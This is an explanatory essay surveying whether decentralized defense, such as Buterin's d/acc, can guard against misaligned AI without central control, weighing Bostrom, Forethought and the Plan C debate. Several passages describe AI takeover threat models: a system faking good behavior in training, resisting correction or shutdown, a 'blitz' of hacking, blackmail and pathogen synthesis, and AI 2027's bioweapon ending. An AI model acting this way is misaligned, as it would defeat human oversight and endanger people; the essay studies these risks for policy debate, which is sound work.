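# Can decentralized, defense-dominant strategies protect against misaligned AI without central control?

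## What the question is, and the terms it needs

AI systems now write and run software, handle messages and money, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some researchers fear that such a system will become *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, and that it will be capable enough to get its way. Some people who share this fear favor centralizing strategies, in which one trusted actor or small coalition holds decisive control over advanced AI so that nobody else can build or release a dangerous system. Others reply that an actor with so much control is itself a danger. They favor decentralized strategies, which rely on many independent actors, none of whom can control the rest, and on making attacks hard to carry out. Whether decentralized strategies can work depends largely on how hard it is to defend against an attacker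 who has AI.

### Misaligned AI and takeover

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some behavior and discouraging other behavior, instead of programming their aims directly, and a system may learn something other than what they intended. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes two ways this happens. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often. The system may also draw the wrong general rule from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

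The worry about misaligned AI concerns systems that plan better than people do. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the argument behind it. Power, resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with almost any unintended goal would have a reason to gather power and to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. Sharadin, a critic they discuss, objects that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power, and that trying to overpower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks shrink as the system's superiority grows, and that more power always helps with a goal that has no limit in time or space. Their answer depends on the system already being far ahead of anyone who might resist it, which is the situation that decentralized strategies try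 to prevent. They consider the argument credible but not yet established.

*Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not they kill anyone. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues cite find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. A system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a position that gave it the opportunity. (People might also hand over so many decisions to AI that control slips away with no hostile act at all, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues treat separately.)

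*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) describes two routes to takeover. On the slow route, an AI system does well in testing and its owners deploy it. Its good behavior may be a pretense: *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains that a clever enough misaligned system could fake good behavior during training, and for some time afterwards, to gain power later. Companies come to depend on the system, then perhaps government offices and armed forces. It uses that position to take control of factories and robots. Once entrenched, it attacks, perhaps with an engineered disease or a mass of autonomous weapons, and disables military command at the same time.

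The sudden route, which Otto and SammyDMartin call a "blitz", starts inside the laboratory, during development or soon after. The system doesn't need to be superhuman at everything; it might be exceptional at hacking and roughly as good as a person at long-term planning. It attacks power, finance and communications networks, tries to get someone to synthesize a known pathogen, and blackmails people for money or help. It aims to cause enough chaos to survive and gain strength. A careful system would not take this gamble, so some writers conclude that nobody will see early, failed attempts. Otto and SammyDMartin think such attempts are plausible because a system that expects its developers to delete it loses little by trying, and because it may overrate its chances.

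Against a blitz, defenders need hardened networks and quick detection in place beforehand. These help much less against a patient system that everyone trusts, because it already has the passwords. Defending against such a system means finding out its goals or never giving it so much access.

### Why one fear leads to opposite plans

If a single misaligned system is enough for disaster, every additional project that builds advanced AI adds to the risk. For illustration, if each project independently had a 1 percent chance of producing such a system, the chance that at least one of fifty projects did so would be about 40 percent. Competition may also raise the risk from each project, since a company afraid of falling behind has a reason to cut its testing short. This reasoning favors having as few projects as possible, and someone with the power to keep the number low.

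The case for many actors begins with the dangers of having a single dominant one. If that actor's AI is misaligned, nobody of comparable strength remains to stop it. If the AI obeys, the people in charge could subjugate everyone else, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power". Good intentions at the start offer little protection. Cotton-Barratt (2024) explains in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* that people and organizations behave decently in part because others reward them for it and punish them when they do not. An actor with enough power escapes these pressures, and those around it stop bringing bad news, so its picture of the world also becomes inaccurate.

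*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a single project could also more easily give its systems secret loyalties to one person, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or outdoes skilled people at nearly all intellectual work.) Even a controller who isn't corrupt and whose AI isn't treacherous can be mistaken, for instance about whether its system is safe, and if it has competitors, someone else may notice the mistake.

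Having many actors does not guarantee that they will correct one another. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways, and warns that if the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. Many projects with the same flaw may therefore protect people no better than a single project would. Cotton-Barratt, whose essay is deliberately one-sided, grants that decentralized development may also make it harder to agree on high safety standards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) seems right to conclude that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether anyone can contest decisions.

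### How centralized is centralized?

Centralization comes in degrees. In the least centralized case, developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run and nobody can recall. In March 2026, the writer Ramez Naam estimated in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* that the best of these were about three months behind the top proprietary models. He also dismissed hopes of monopolizing AI or making it safe through strict control. In a more centralized case, several companies compete and keep their best models on their own servers. The leading American developers work this way, and Cotra judged in June 2026 that they were within a few months of one another.

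Under licensing, companies still build and compete, but only if they meet official conditions, as with nuclear power plants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes something close to this. One or more corporations would develop AGI within a framework that a government defines, and investors from many countries would own the shares.

An international treaty body could either build AGI itself or stop everyone from building it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* develops the first option and includes a plain-English draft treaty. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat, the organization that states founded to own a global satellite network, as a model. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, favor the second option. In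 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they want states to prepare the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI worldwide, and eventually to use them. A body that enforced such a halt would have great power to forbid AI development, but nobody would hold the most dangerous systems.

A single national project concentrates power further. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the proposal as part of a race they oppose. They argue that a state that gained a decisive advantage could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped the state's control might take the top place. The most centralized case is one actor with surveillance over the whole world, able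 to find and stop every rival project. No one has this power now, but it might come about without a plan. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a fast enough jump in capability, the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

Barnett and Scher rate each of four arrangements on four dangers. "Light touch" is roughly the present system of competing companies. Under "threat of sabotage", countries hold back each other's AI progress by threatening to disrupt it.

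| Arrangement | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

These judgments come from two people who favor the halt and think disaster is the default outcome. Even so, they do not expect a national project to reduce the risk of losing control to AI below "high". They think centralizing helps keep dangerous tools from malicious people, while going slowly or stopping lowers the risk from misaligned AI.

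### Value lock-in

*Value lock-in* happens when one group's values become so entrenched that later generations cannot change them. Past tyrannies ended because the ruler died, soldiers refused an order, or a rival state survived outside their reach. Advanced AI could weaken all of these checks. Software does not age, so it can keep following the same instructions indefinitely. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a head of state who deploys military AI loyal to one person, which would leave no soldiers to refuse an order. A worldwide lead in AI would leave no rival state out of reach. A misaligned AI that took over would presumably entrench its own aims in the same ways.

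Centralizing control of AI may be irreversible. Several projects can merge next year if that looks wise, but a single controller with a decisive advantage would have to give up its power voluntarily. Cotton-Barratt notes that it would have a reason to refuse, since keeping power keeps its options open. Its founders could build in checks and balances, but Forethought observes that these would be easier to abandon because they would be a matter of policy, not of competitive survival. This is a reason to keep power divided for now if we are unsure which plan is right.

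Decentralization also involves irreversible steps. Nobody can take back a released model, and an AI takeover would be equally final whether the system came from the first project or the fiftieth. There may be little time to learn from an error. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research to compress decades of change into years or months, and to bring hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They list takeover by humans as well as by AI among the challenges ahead.

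### Walls, cannon and the offense-defense balance

The *offense-defense balance* compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. A domain is defense-dominant when defending takes fewer resources, and offense-dominant when attacking takes fewer. New technology can shift the balance. In the Middle Ages, a small garrison behind high stone walls could hold off a much larger army, which often had to starve it out. By the late fifteenth century, good siege cannon could break such walls in days. Builders responded with low, thick ramparts backed with earth, which cannonballs damaged far less, and sieges grew long again.

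Cannon mattered for politics as well as war. A lord behind high walls could defy a king, but a king with cannon could force him to submit. Historians dispute how much of the growth of royal power cannon explain. The question about AI involves the same mechanism, in which effective defenses let many small powers coexist.

The debate therefore depends on how easy defense is, because the easier it is, the safer it is to leave power divided. The calculation with fifty imaginary projects assumed that a misaligned system always wins once it exists. Suppose instead that the other forty-nine projects, with their own AIs and well-protected infrastructure, defeat ninety-nine such systems out of a hundred. The risk of takeover then drops from about 40 percent to about half a percent, which is lower than the 1 percent risk from a lone project, whose AI would have no equal to stop it. If one attack in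 five succeeded, the risk would be almost 10 percent, and the lone project would be safer. With these numbers, the two risks are equal when about one attack in fifty succeeds.

The calculation leaves out that a single careful project might be less likely to go wrong than each of fifty hurried ones, that similar AIs might fail together, and that the people controlling a single project might abuse their power. Formal models add detail about how the offense-defense balance shifts as both sides spend more, but the conclusion remains conditional.

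The condition may hold in one domain and fail in another. Otto and SammyDMartin rate biology as strongly offense-dominant at present and computer security as moderately so, and think that physical defense depends on the context, though they call these ratings speculative. An attacker can choose where to attack, so strong defense on average is little reassurance. Their "single domain theorem" is that if offense wins in just one domain, and victory there is sufficient for takeover, then strong defenses everywhere else do not help. Some defeats are survivable. A country can lose a great deal to online fraud and carry on, but it might not survive an engineered plague. Decentralized strategies can therefore tolerate some defeats, provided that defense holds wherever a single defeat would be final.

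Supporters of central control expect defense to fail in at least one domain, and conclude that somebody must be able to stop every dangerous project. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general form of that expectation. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is the program of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It aims to shift the balance toward defense by speeding up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power. Some who doubt that defenses will be ready in time look to a pivotal act, in which one actor ends the danger from other AI projects with a single decisive action. Their critics prefer a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions bring about the same change of course. Advocates of a balance of power want several states, companies or AIs to be strong enough to keep any other from dominating. Those who put societal resilience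 first assume that some attacks will get through, and want institutions and infrastructure that can take the damage and recover.

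## The case for central control

The broadest argument that defense will eventually fail concerns technology in general. Arguments about AI add reasons to expect the failure soon and to think that waiting makes it harder to prevent.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

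His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his version, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled physicists would have guessed why. Glass and metal would have been too common to confiscate. Sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city, for extortion, for revenge or out of curiosity, and others would have followed.

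Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things almost everyone condemns. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many actors pursue money or status, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

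He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain from doing a little damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
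| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy a technology is to use and how destructive it is, and more of one can make up for less of the other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, one success would be enough to devastate civilization.

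Misaligned AI could fall under several of these types. Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. If training became cheap, any of thousands of groups might build a dangerous system, which would resemble Type 1. A developer that wrongly believed its system was safe could cause a Type 0 accident.

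### Four responses to a black ball

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, the first of which is to restrict technology. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and ruinous, but he favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an idea also found in Buterin's defensive acceleration. Even if every possible technology eventually arrives, it helps to have a vaccine before the bioweapon it protects against. But good timing is not enough if protection always remains much harder than destruction, and Bostrom and the advocates of decentralized defense disagree on this point.

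The second response is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The effect is small because nobody knows how deadly a black-ball weapon would be. Devastation could require one attacker, a thousand, or a hundred thousand, and halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number required lies between the old number and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, the halving makes a difference in about 5 to 10 percent of cases.

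That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To illustrate policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings in real time, and human officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. But policing within countries cannot stop states from attacking one another, and a state might refuse to police its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Global governance would have to deal with both problems. Bostrom concludes that the two measures together, but neither alone, would stabilize most vulnerabilities.

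Bostrom argues against waiting until a particular danger appears before building these controls, because the warning might last only days or hours, while a reliable surveillance system takes years to build. He also notes that both superpowers acknowledged the danger of nuclear weapons for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. He suggests building the capacity and keeping it mostly unused, and admits that this creates a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, several independent parties might have to consent before the system could operate.

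Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He notes that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He adds that, in theory, one superpower strong enough to impose order in an emergency would satisfy the argument. The economist Robin Hanson, responding to the idea before its publication, doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) also warned about relying too much on governance.

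Misaligned AI makes Bostrom's Panopticon more dangerous. The software that interprets its recordings would probably be very capable. If that software were misaligned, or if a misaligned system broke into it, the misaligned AI could watch everyone on Earth and send alerts to police who are used to acting on them. The Panopticon works best against human attackers, and using it against misaligned AI assumes that someone has already built a trustworthy AI.

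### Why waiting makes enforcement harder

Supporters of central control want it early because of the proliferation argument, which a researcher who works on limiting the spread of offensive AI sets out in an online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* The argument is that advanced AI will make some extremely destructive weapons cheap, while more efficient methods quickly reduce the cost of training a system with a given capability. If that cost fell by two-thirds each year, for illustration, a system that cost $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. Inspectors who now have to watch a handful of enormous data centers would then have to watch universities, small companies and criminal groups. Each year of delay would therefore make enforcement more intrusive and less effective.

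Deterrence cannot fill the gap, according to the essay, because it breaks down as the number of armed actors grows. If each actor has a 0.1 percent chance per year of launching a catastrophic attack, whether from madness, error or a misaligned system, the chance of at least one attack in a decade is about 2 percent with two actors and about 63 percent with a hundred. Cold War deterrence involved very few actors, so it does not show that deterrence would work among a hundred.

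The researcher doubts that defense will keep up. An attacker can overwhelm preparations for one pandemic by releasing two at once. Missile interceptors can't stop a bomb in a shipping container. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop familiar pathogens but fail against mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The essay also makes the stronger claim that spending on defense must grow exponentially as threats multiply while spending on attack grows only linearly, but it gives no calculation to support this. Protecting against one more threat doesn't necessarily multiply the cost of protecting against the others, and some defenses, such as clean indoor air, work against many pathogens at once. The researcher's argument doesn't depend on this claim, though, because a single cheap weapon that nobody can stop would be enough.

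The researcher expects the United States and China to nationalize the first laboratories to build superintelligence, then cooperate to keep others from following, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. They might take over the whole AI supply chain. Everyone else could still use AI, but only after a central authority had removed its dangerous abilities, so a medical system could develop drugs but not help with bioweapons. These controls would have to continue indefinitely, since the cost of building a forbidden system would keep falling.

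The researcher thinks most people might still live well under such a monopoly, because advanced AI would make it very cheap to provide for everyone and only a few of the rulers would need to care. Those few would also hold terrible weapons and could deter the rest from harming the public. A commenter on the essay objects that rulers also want to dominate, often more than they want to be generous. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its regime from foreigners, but its citizens have no comparable threat against the regime. The commenter argues that firearms gave peasants political weight because a peasant could learn to kill a knight, and that cheap offensive weapons might do the same for ordinary people. The objection is serious, but threats deter only those who fear retaliation, and the proliferation argument is mainly about people and machines that don't.

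The worry gained some support in late 2026, when US security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid change of encryption methods. Mowshowitz (2026) then predicted in *AI #197* that AI would gain abilities nobody had planned for, and that the consequences might be terrifying if American firms' closed models did not have a large lead. On this view, a lead gives defenders time to repair what the most advanced systems can break.

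### Plan C

Safety-minded companies could also use such a lead to work on misalignment. A proposal based on this idea caused a long argument in autumn 2026. Many people who feared superintelligence were urging these companies to stop building it, and their employees to quit, whatever competitors did. The blogger Scott Alexander called this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and criticized it in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA's supporters also wanted countries to ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others kept racing.

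*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Alexander writes that his first choice is for everyone, governments included, to agree on a mutual pause. His second is for the companies most committed to alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) to work out a pause among themselves. He calls working toward a global pause Plan A, and Plan C covers what to do without one. Under Plan C, as *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) summarizes it, the safety-minded companies race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

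Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reconstructs the reasoning that a global pause would be best, and people should try for it, but it probably won't happen. Much of humanity's chance of surviving therefore depends on what happens without a pause, and if the careful companies stop, the careless ones take the lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, adds that close monitoring, and delays when something looks wrong, cost money, and a company can afford them only with a lead and some market power.

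Plan C uses a lead over rivals as time for safety work, so its value depends on how long the lead is. If the lead at the critical moment were about three months, Naam's estimate of the gap for open-weight models, the safety-minded companies would have only that long to make a superintelligent system safe, unless they had first raced harder or found a way to slow the others. They would also have to judge correctly how close their rivals were. When time ran out, they would have to release the system in whatever state it had reached or let someone else go first.

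Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause is unlikely, and he is unsure whether alignment under Plan C is hopeless. He disputes the claim that resignations and calls to stop do much damage to Plan C, and expects reasonable versions of them to help it on balance. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the opposing view. A company could announce that it had stopped capabilities research, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. Such a pause would risk only part of its lead. Irving grants that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and that companies do not usually act on such evidence.

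### Buterin's objection and Alexander's answer

In his reply of November 28, 2026, Buterin compares Plan C with the openly nationalistic view, common in American technology circles, that the right side should win the AI race. He writes that the tone differs but the reasoning is the same: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first. He argues against Alexander using a distinction Alexander himself drew in the 2010s between symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric ones, such as honest argument, which work better for those who are right. Buterin considers racing to superintelligence a symmetric weapon. He suspects that in a typical conflict each side has good reason to think itself right, so a rule that lets anyone convinced of being right race leads everyone to race.

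According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin also thinks that Plan C turns into a race if several groups adopt it. Each laboratory would see faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. Laboratories would have reason to be secretive to protect a lead, and they would trust fewer people. Buterin doubts that the leading company could keep control under this pressure.

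Alexander answered within days, in the passage that Pace quotes. He accepts that the safety-minded companies may fail to agree on a pause, but he rejects the idea that people should press the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He thinks war is evil and wants nuclear disarmament, but he would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

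In a December 3 post, Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would have no reason to spare the citizens. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and because its own people are more upstanding.

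The comparisons differ in whether the better side's weapon endangers everyone. A Ukrainian victory would not put the world at risk, and a nuclear stockpile does not launch itself, but a misaligned AI built by careful people might still take over. Let *p* be the chance of takeover if careless companies get there first, *q* the chance if careful ones do, and *r* the increase in the chance of a lasting worldwide halt if the careful ones stop now. Supposing that a halt prevents takeover, stopping carries a risk of (1 − *r*) × *p*, and Plan C is safer if *q* is lower than that. Suppose *p* is 50 percent and *q* is 30 percent. If stopping adds a 20 percent chance of a halt, it leaves a 40 percent risk of takeover, so Plan C is safer. If it adds a 50 percent chance, the risk falls to 25 percent, and stopping is safer. Mowshowitz's summary of Alexander's case includes the claim that SURA lowers even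 the odds of a global pause, which would make *r* negative. Alexander's critics think that resignations and public warnings raise those odds.

The formula covers only AI takeover. Buterin also worries about what happens if Plan C works and a few companies control an obedient superintelligence, and the comparison with Ukraine does not address that risk.

### Would a single project be safer?

Plan C might leave one company in front. Governments could also deliberately create a single project, which might end the race between companies. Forethought examined this option for Western AI development and found its benefits smaller and less certain than they look. Teams inside one project could still compete, while rival companies have some reason to inspect each other's systems and publish safety research. Regulation could also restrain the worst of the companies' racing.

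A central project could strengthen or weaken the American position in its competition with China. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, allowing more time for caution later. But China might respond by pooling its own, and might try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The project could also become slow and bureaucratic. Forethought counts this as a possible disadvantage in the race, but someone who thinks, as Barnett and Scher do, that going slowly reduces the danger might welcome it. However, a government that created a project to beat China would find it politically hard to stop at the critical moment.

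Security is the strongest practical argument for a single project. If AI makes cheap, unstoppable weapons possible, a thief who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained system, may be able to build such weapons. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money for protecting them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and hostile states might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought expects that a single project would be better at keeping the weights from ordinary criminals than from China, which would have the skill and an even stronger motive to steal them. The US government could also provide or require strong security at several companies, though Forethought says it has no special expertise here.

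The most predictable effect of centralizing AI development in a single project is concentrated power. Several companies compete to sell advanced AI to the rest of the world, while a single project could keep its best systems for itself. Because there is only one president, a single project would probably also become more closely tied to the government than several would. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, but it would reconsider if only one project could be made secure, or if regulation could not restrain several companies. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many others do. A higher estimate would justify a single project only if centralizing also lowered the risk substantially, which Forethought doubts.

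Some people think one project will end up dominant anyway, because self-improving AI could turn a small lead into an unbeatable one. They conclude that governments should design that project well now. Forethought answers that governments could limit the lead by making the leading company sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a project shared between governments, but Forethought describes the series as unfinished and does not currently plan to continue it.

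Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them, and it describes two compromises. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models near the frontier with many companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep building their own systems but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one.

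## Defensive acceleration

Both of Forethought's compromises need a central body that people would trust with a great deal of power over AI. Buterin doubts that anyone can provide one. In 2023 he ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather let a single group monopolize highly advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. The group was a corporation in some polls and a government or multinational body in others. Respondents preferred delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. People who answer Buterin's polls probably distrust authority more than most, but a plan for central control would need support from such people too.

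Buterin reported the polls in *My techno-optimism* (2023), the essay that introduced d/acc. The "acc" comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to speed up technology in general. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" refers to the older idea, which Bostrom shares, that protective technologies should come first. Buterin adds the requirement that they work without an authority that decides who deserves protection.

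### Four domains

Two of Buterin's four domains of defense concern the physical world, one at the scale of cities and armies and the other at the scale of microbes. The other two concern information. "Cyber defense" covers attacks where reasonable people agree who the attacker is, such as password theft. "Info defense" covers scams, rumors and propaganda, where people often disagree about who the attacker is.

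In the large-scale physical domain, Buterin cares more about resilient infrastructure than about weapons. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so equipment that lets a town manage without distant suppliers would save many lives, and such equipment is hard to use for attack. His model is Starlink, the satellite network that kept Ukraine online after Russia's invasion. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked for a "Starlink of electricity", meaning solar power that each home or village owns. Solar panels fit d/acc better than Starlink, which frees a village from cables but is run by one company that could cut the village off.

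The main biological example is cleaning indoor air. When an infected person talks in a closed room, virus particles can stay in the air for about an hour. Buterin estimates that good filters or ultraviolet lamps could cut this to about a minute. The equipment works against pathogens nobody has identified yet and doesn't require stay-at-home orders. He thinks that cleaner air, quick testing and stronger immunity could together stop every existing airborne disease from spreading.

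Buterin's favorite tool for cyber defense is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Websites now protect themselves from floods of fake visitors by setting puzzles, which AI can solve, or by requiring visitors to identify themselves. With a zero-knowledge proof, a visitor could use the digital signature in a passport to prove that they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen. The same person always generates the same anonymous code, so one attacker can't pose as a million visitors.

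Community Notes on the social network X is an example of info defense. Users write corrections to misleading posts, and an algorithm displays the corrections that people across the political spectrum approve of, which are not always the most popular. Anyone can inspect the algorithm, and no editor decides what is true. Buterin acknowledges that some people consider Community Notes far too weak for the job.

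In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin matches three of the domains to ways an AI might take over the world. It could hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. On Otto and SammyDMartin's slow route, a patient, trusted AI relies mainly on persuasion, where d/acc's tools look weakest. Community Notes corrects false statements, but such an AI might say nothing false for years.

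### What each part is for

Buterin explains why d/acc needs all three of its main parts by considering programs that drop one. Without the defensive part, everyone gets more powerful tools but not better protection. This may keep whichever group one fears from ruling the world. But as long as attacking is easy, a catastrophe can happen at any time, or someone can offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. Spreading power among people also doesn't help if AIs as a whole become stronger than humans as a whole.

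Defensive acceleration without decentralization leads toward something like Bostrom's Panopticon. Buterin objects that the central authority may itself be the source of the danger, and he cites Covid as evidence. Several governments had funded research that may have produced the virus, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that it spreads through the air, and compulsory measures provoked a political backlash. The origin of the virus remains in dispute, so the WHO's delay is the strongest example. Many countries relied on this one authority, and its mistake weakened their precautions at the same time.

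Leaving out "acceleration" means trying to keep people safe by slowing technology or economic growth. Buterin objects that this would lead to more deaths and lower incomes, and that whoever cheats would get ahead unless a totalitarian authority prevented it. He grants that restraint can work for a time, as it has so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

Buterin does not apply this last argument to superintelligence. He wants to slow its development, and has proposed legal liability for harm and an emergency mechanism to cut the world's computing power for a year or two. Such a mechanism would need the kind of shared authority that d/acc otherwise tries to avoid.

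### Mountains, islands and castles

Buterin also wants defense to be easy for a political reason. He thinks free societies flourish where it is easy, and that where it is hard, people fight until the strongest rules. Switzerland hands much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and its mountains helped it stay independent when Axis territory surrounded it in the Second World War. In the highlands of Southeast Asia, a region scholars call Zomia, hill peoples lived for centuries beyond the reach of states. Buterin also draws on the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between sea powers and land powers. An island can safely trade and tolerate foreigners. On the Mongolian steppe, an army on horseback could arrive with little warning, so people had to conquer or be conquered.

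Medieval castles are an exception to this pattern, because their walls made defense easy but also let lords safely exploit the peasants outside. Buterin addresses this by saying he wants defense like Switzerland's, not feudalism's, which amounts to admitting that easy defense isn't enough.

Tokugawa Japan is a harder case because it was an island country, and the sea had helped it defeat two Mongol invasions in the thirteenth century. From the 1630s the shoguns, its military rulers, used this security to ban their subjects from traveling abroad, tightly restrict foreign trade and persecute Christians, and their regime lasted more than two centuries. They also limited each lord to a single castle. Japan was therefore easy to defend against invaders, but anyone inside the country who wanted to resist the shogun had little protection.

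Easy defense favors freedom when ordinary people can defend themselves, including against their own rulers. A perfect shield against missiles and drones would protect a dictatorship as well as a democracy, and nobody outside could rescue the dictatorship's subjects. An air filter or a solar panel gives a government no new power over the people who own it. Buterin makes the related point that someone might start building weapons to help Ukraine and, a year later, see them used in a very different war.

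### What if both sides have AI?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. In one of its two endings, the leading American company, OpenBrain, races against China and wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. An AI named Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently until almost everyone carries them, and then triggers them with a chemical spray, after which drones kill the few survivors.

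In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the AI 2027 scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument, but asks why it wouldn't also help people defend themselves. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029, yet people seem to defend themselves with little more than they have today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. Devices that sequence unknown viruses in the environment would probably detect a silent plague before it reached everyone.

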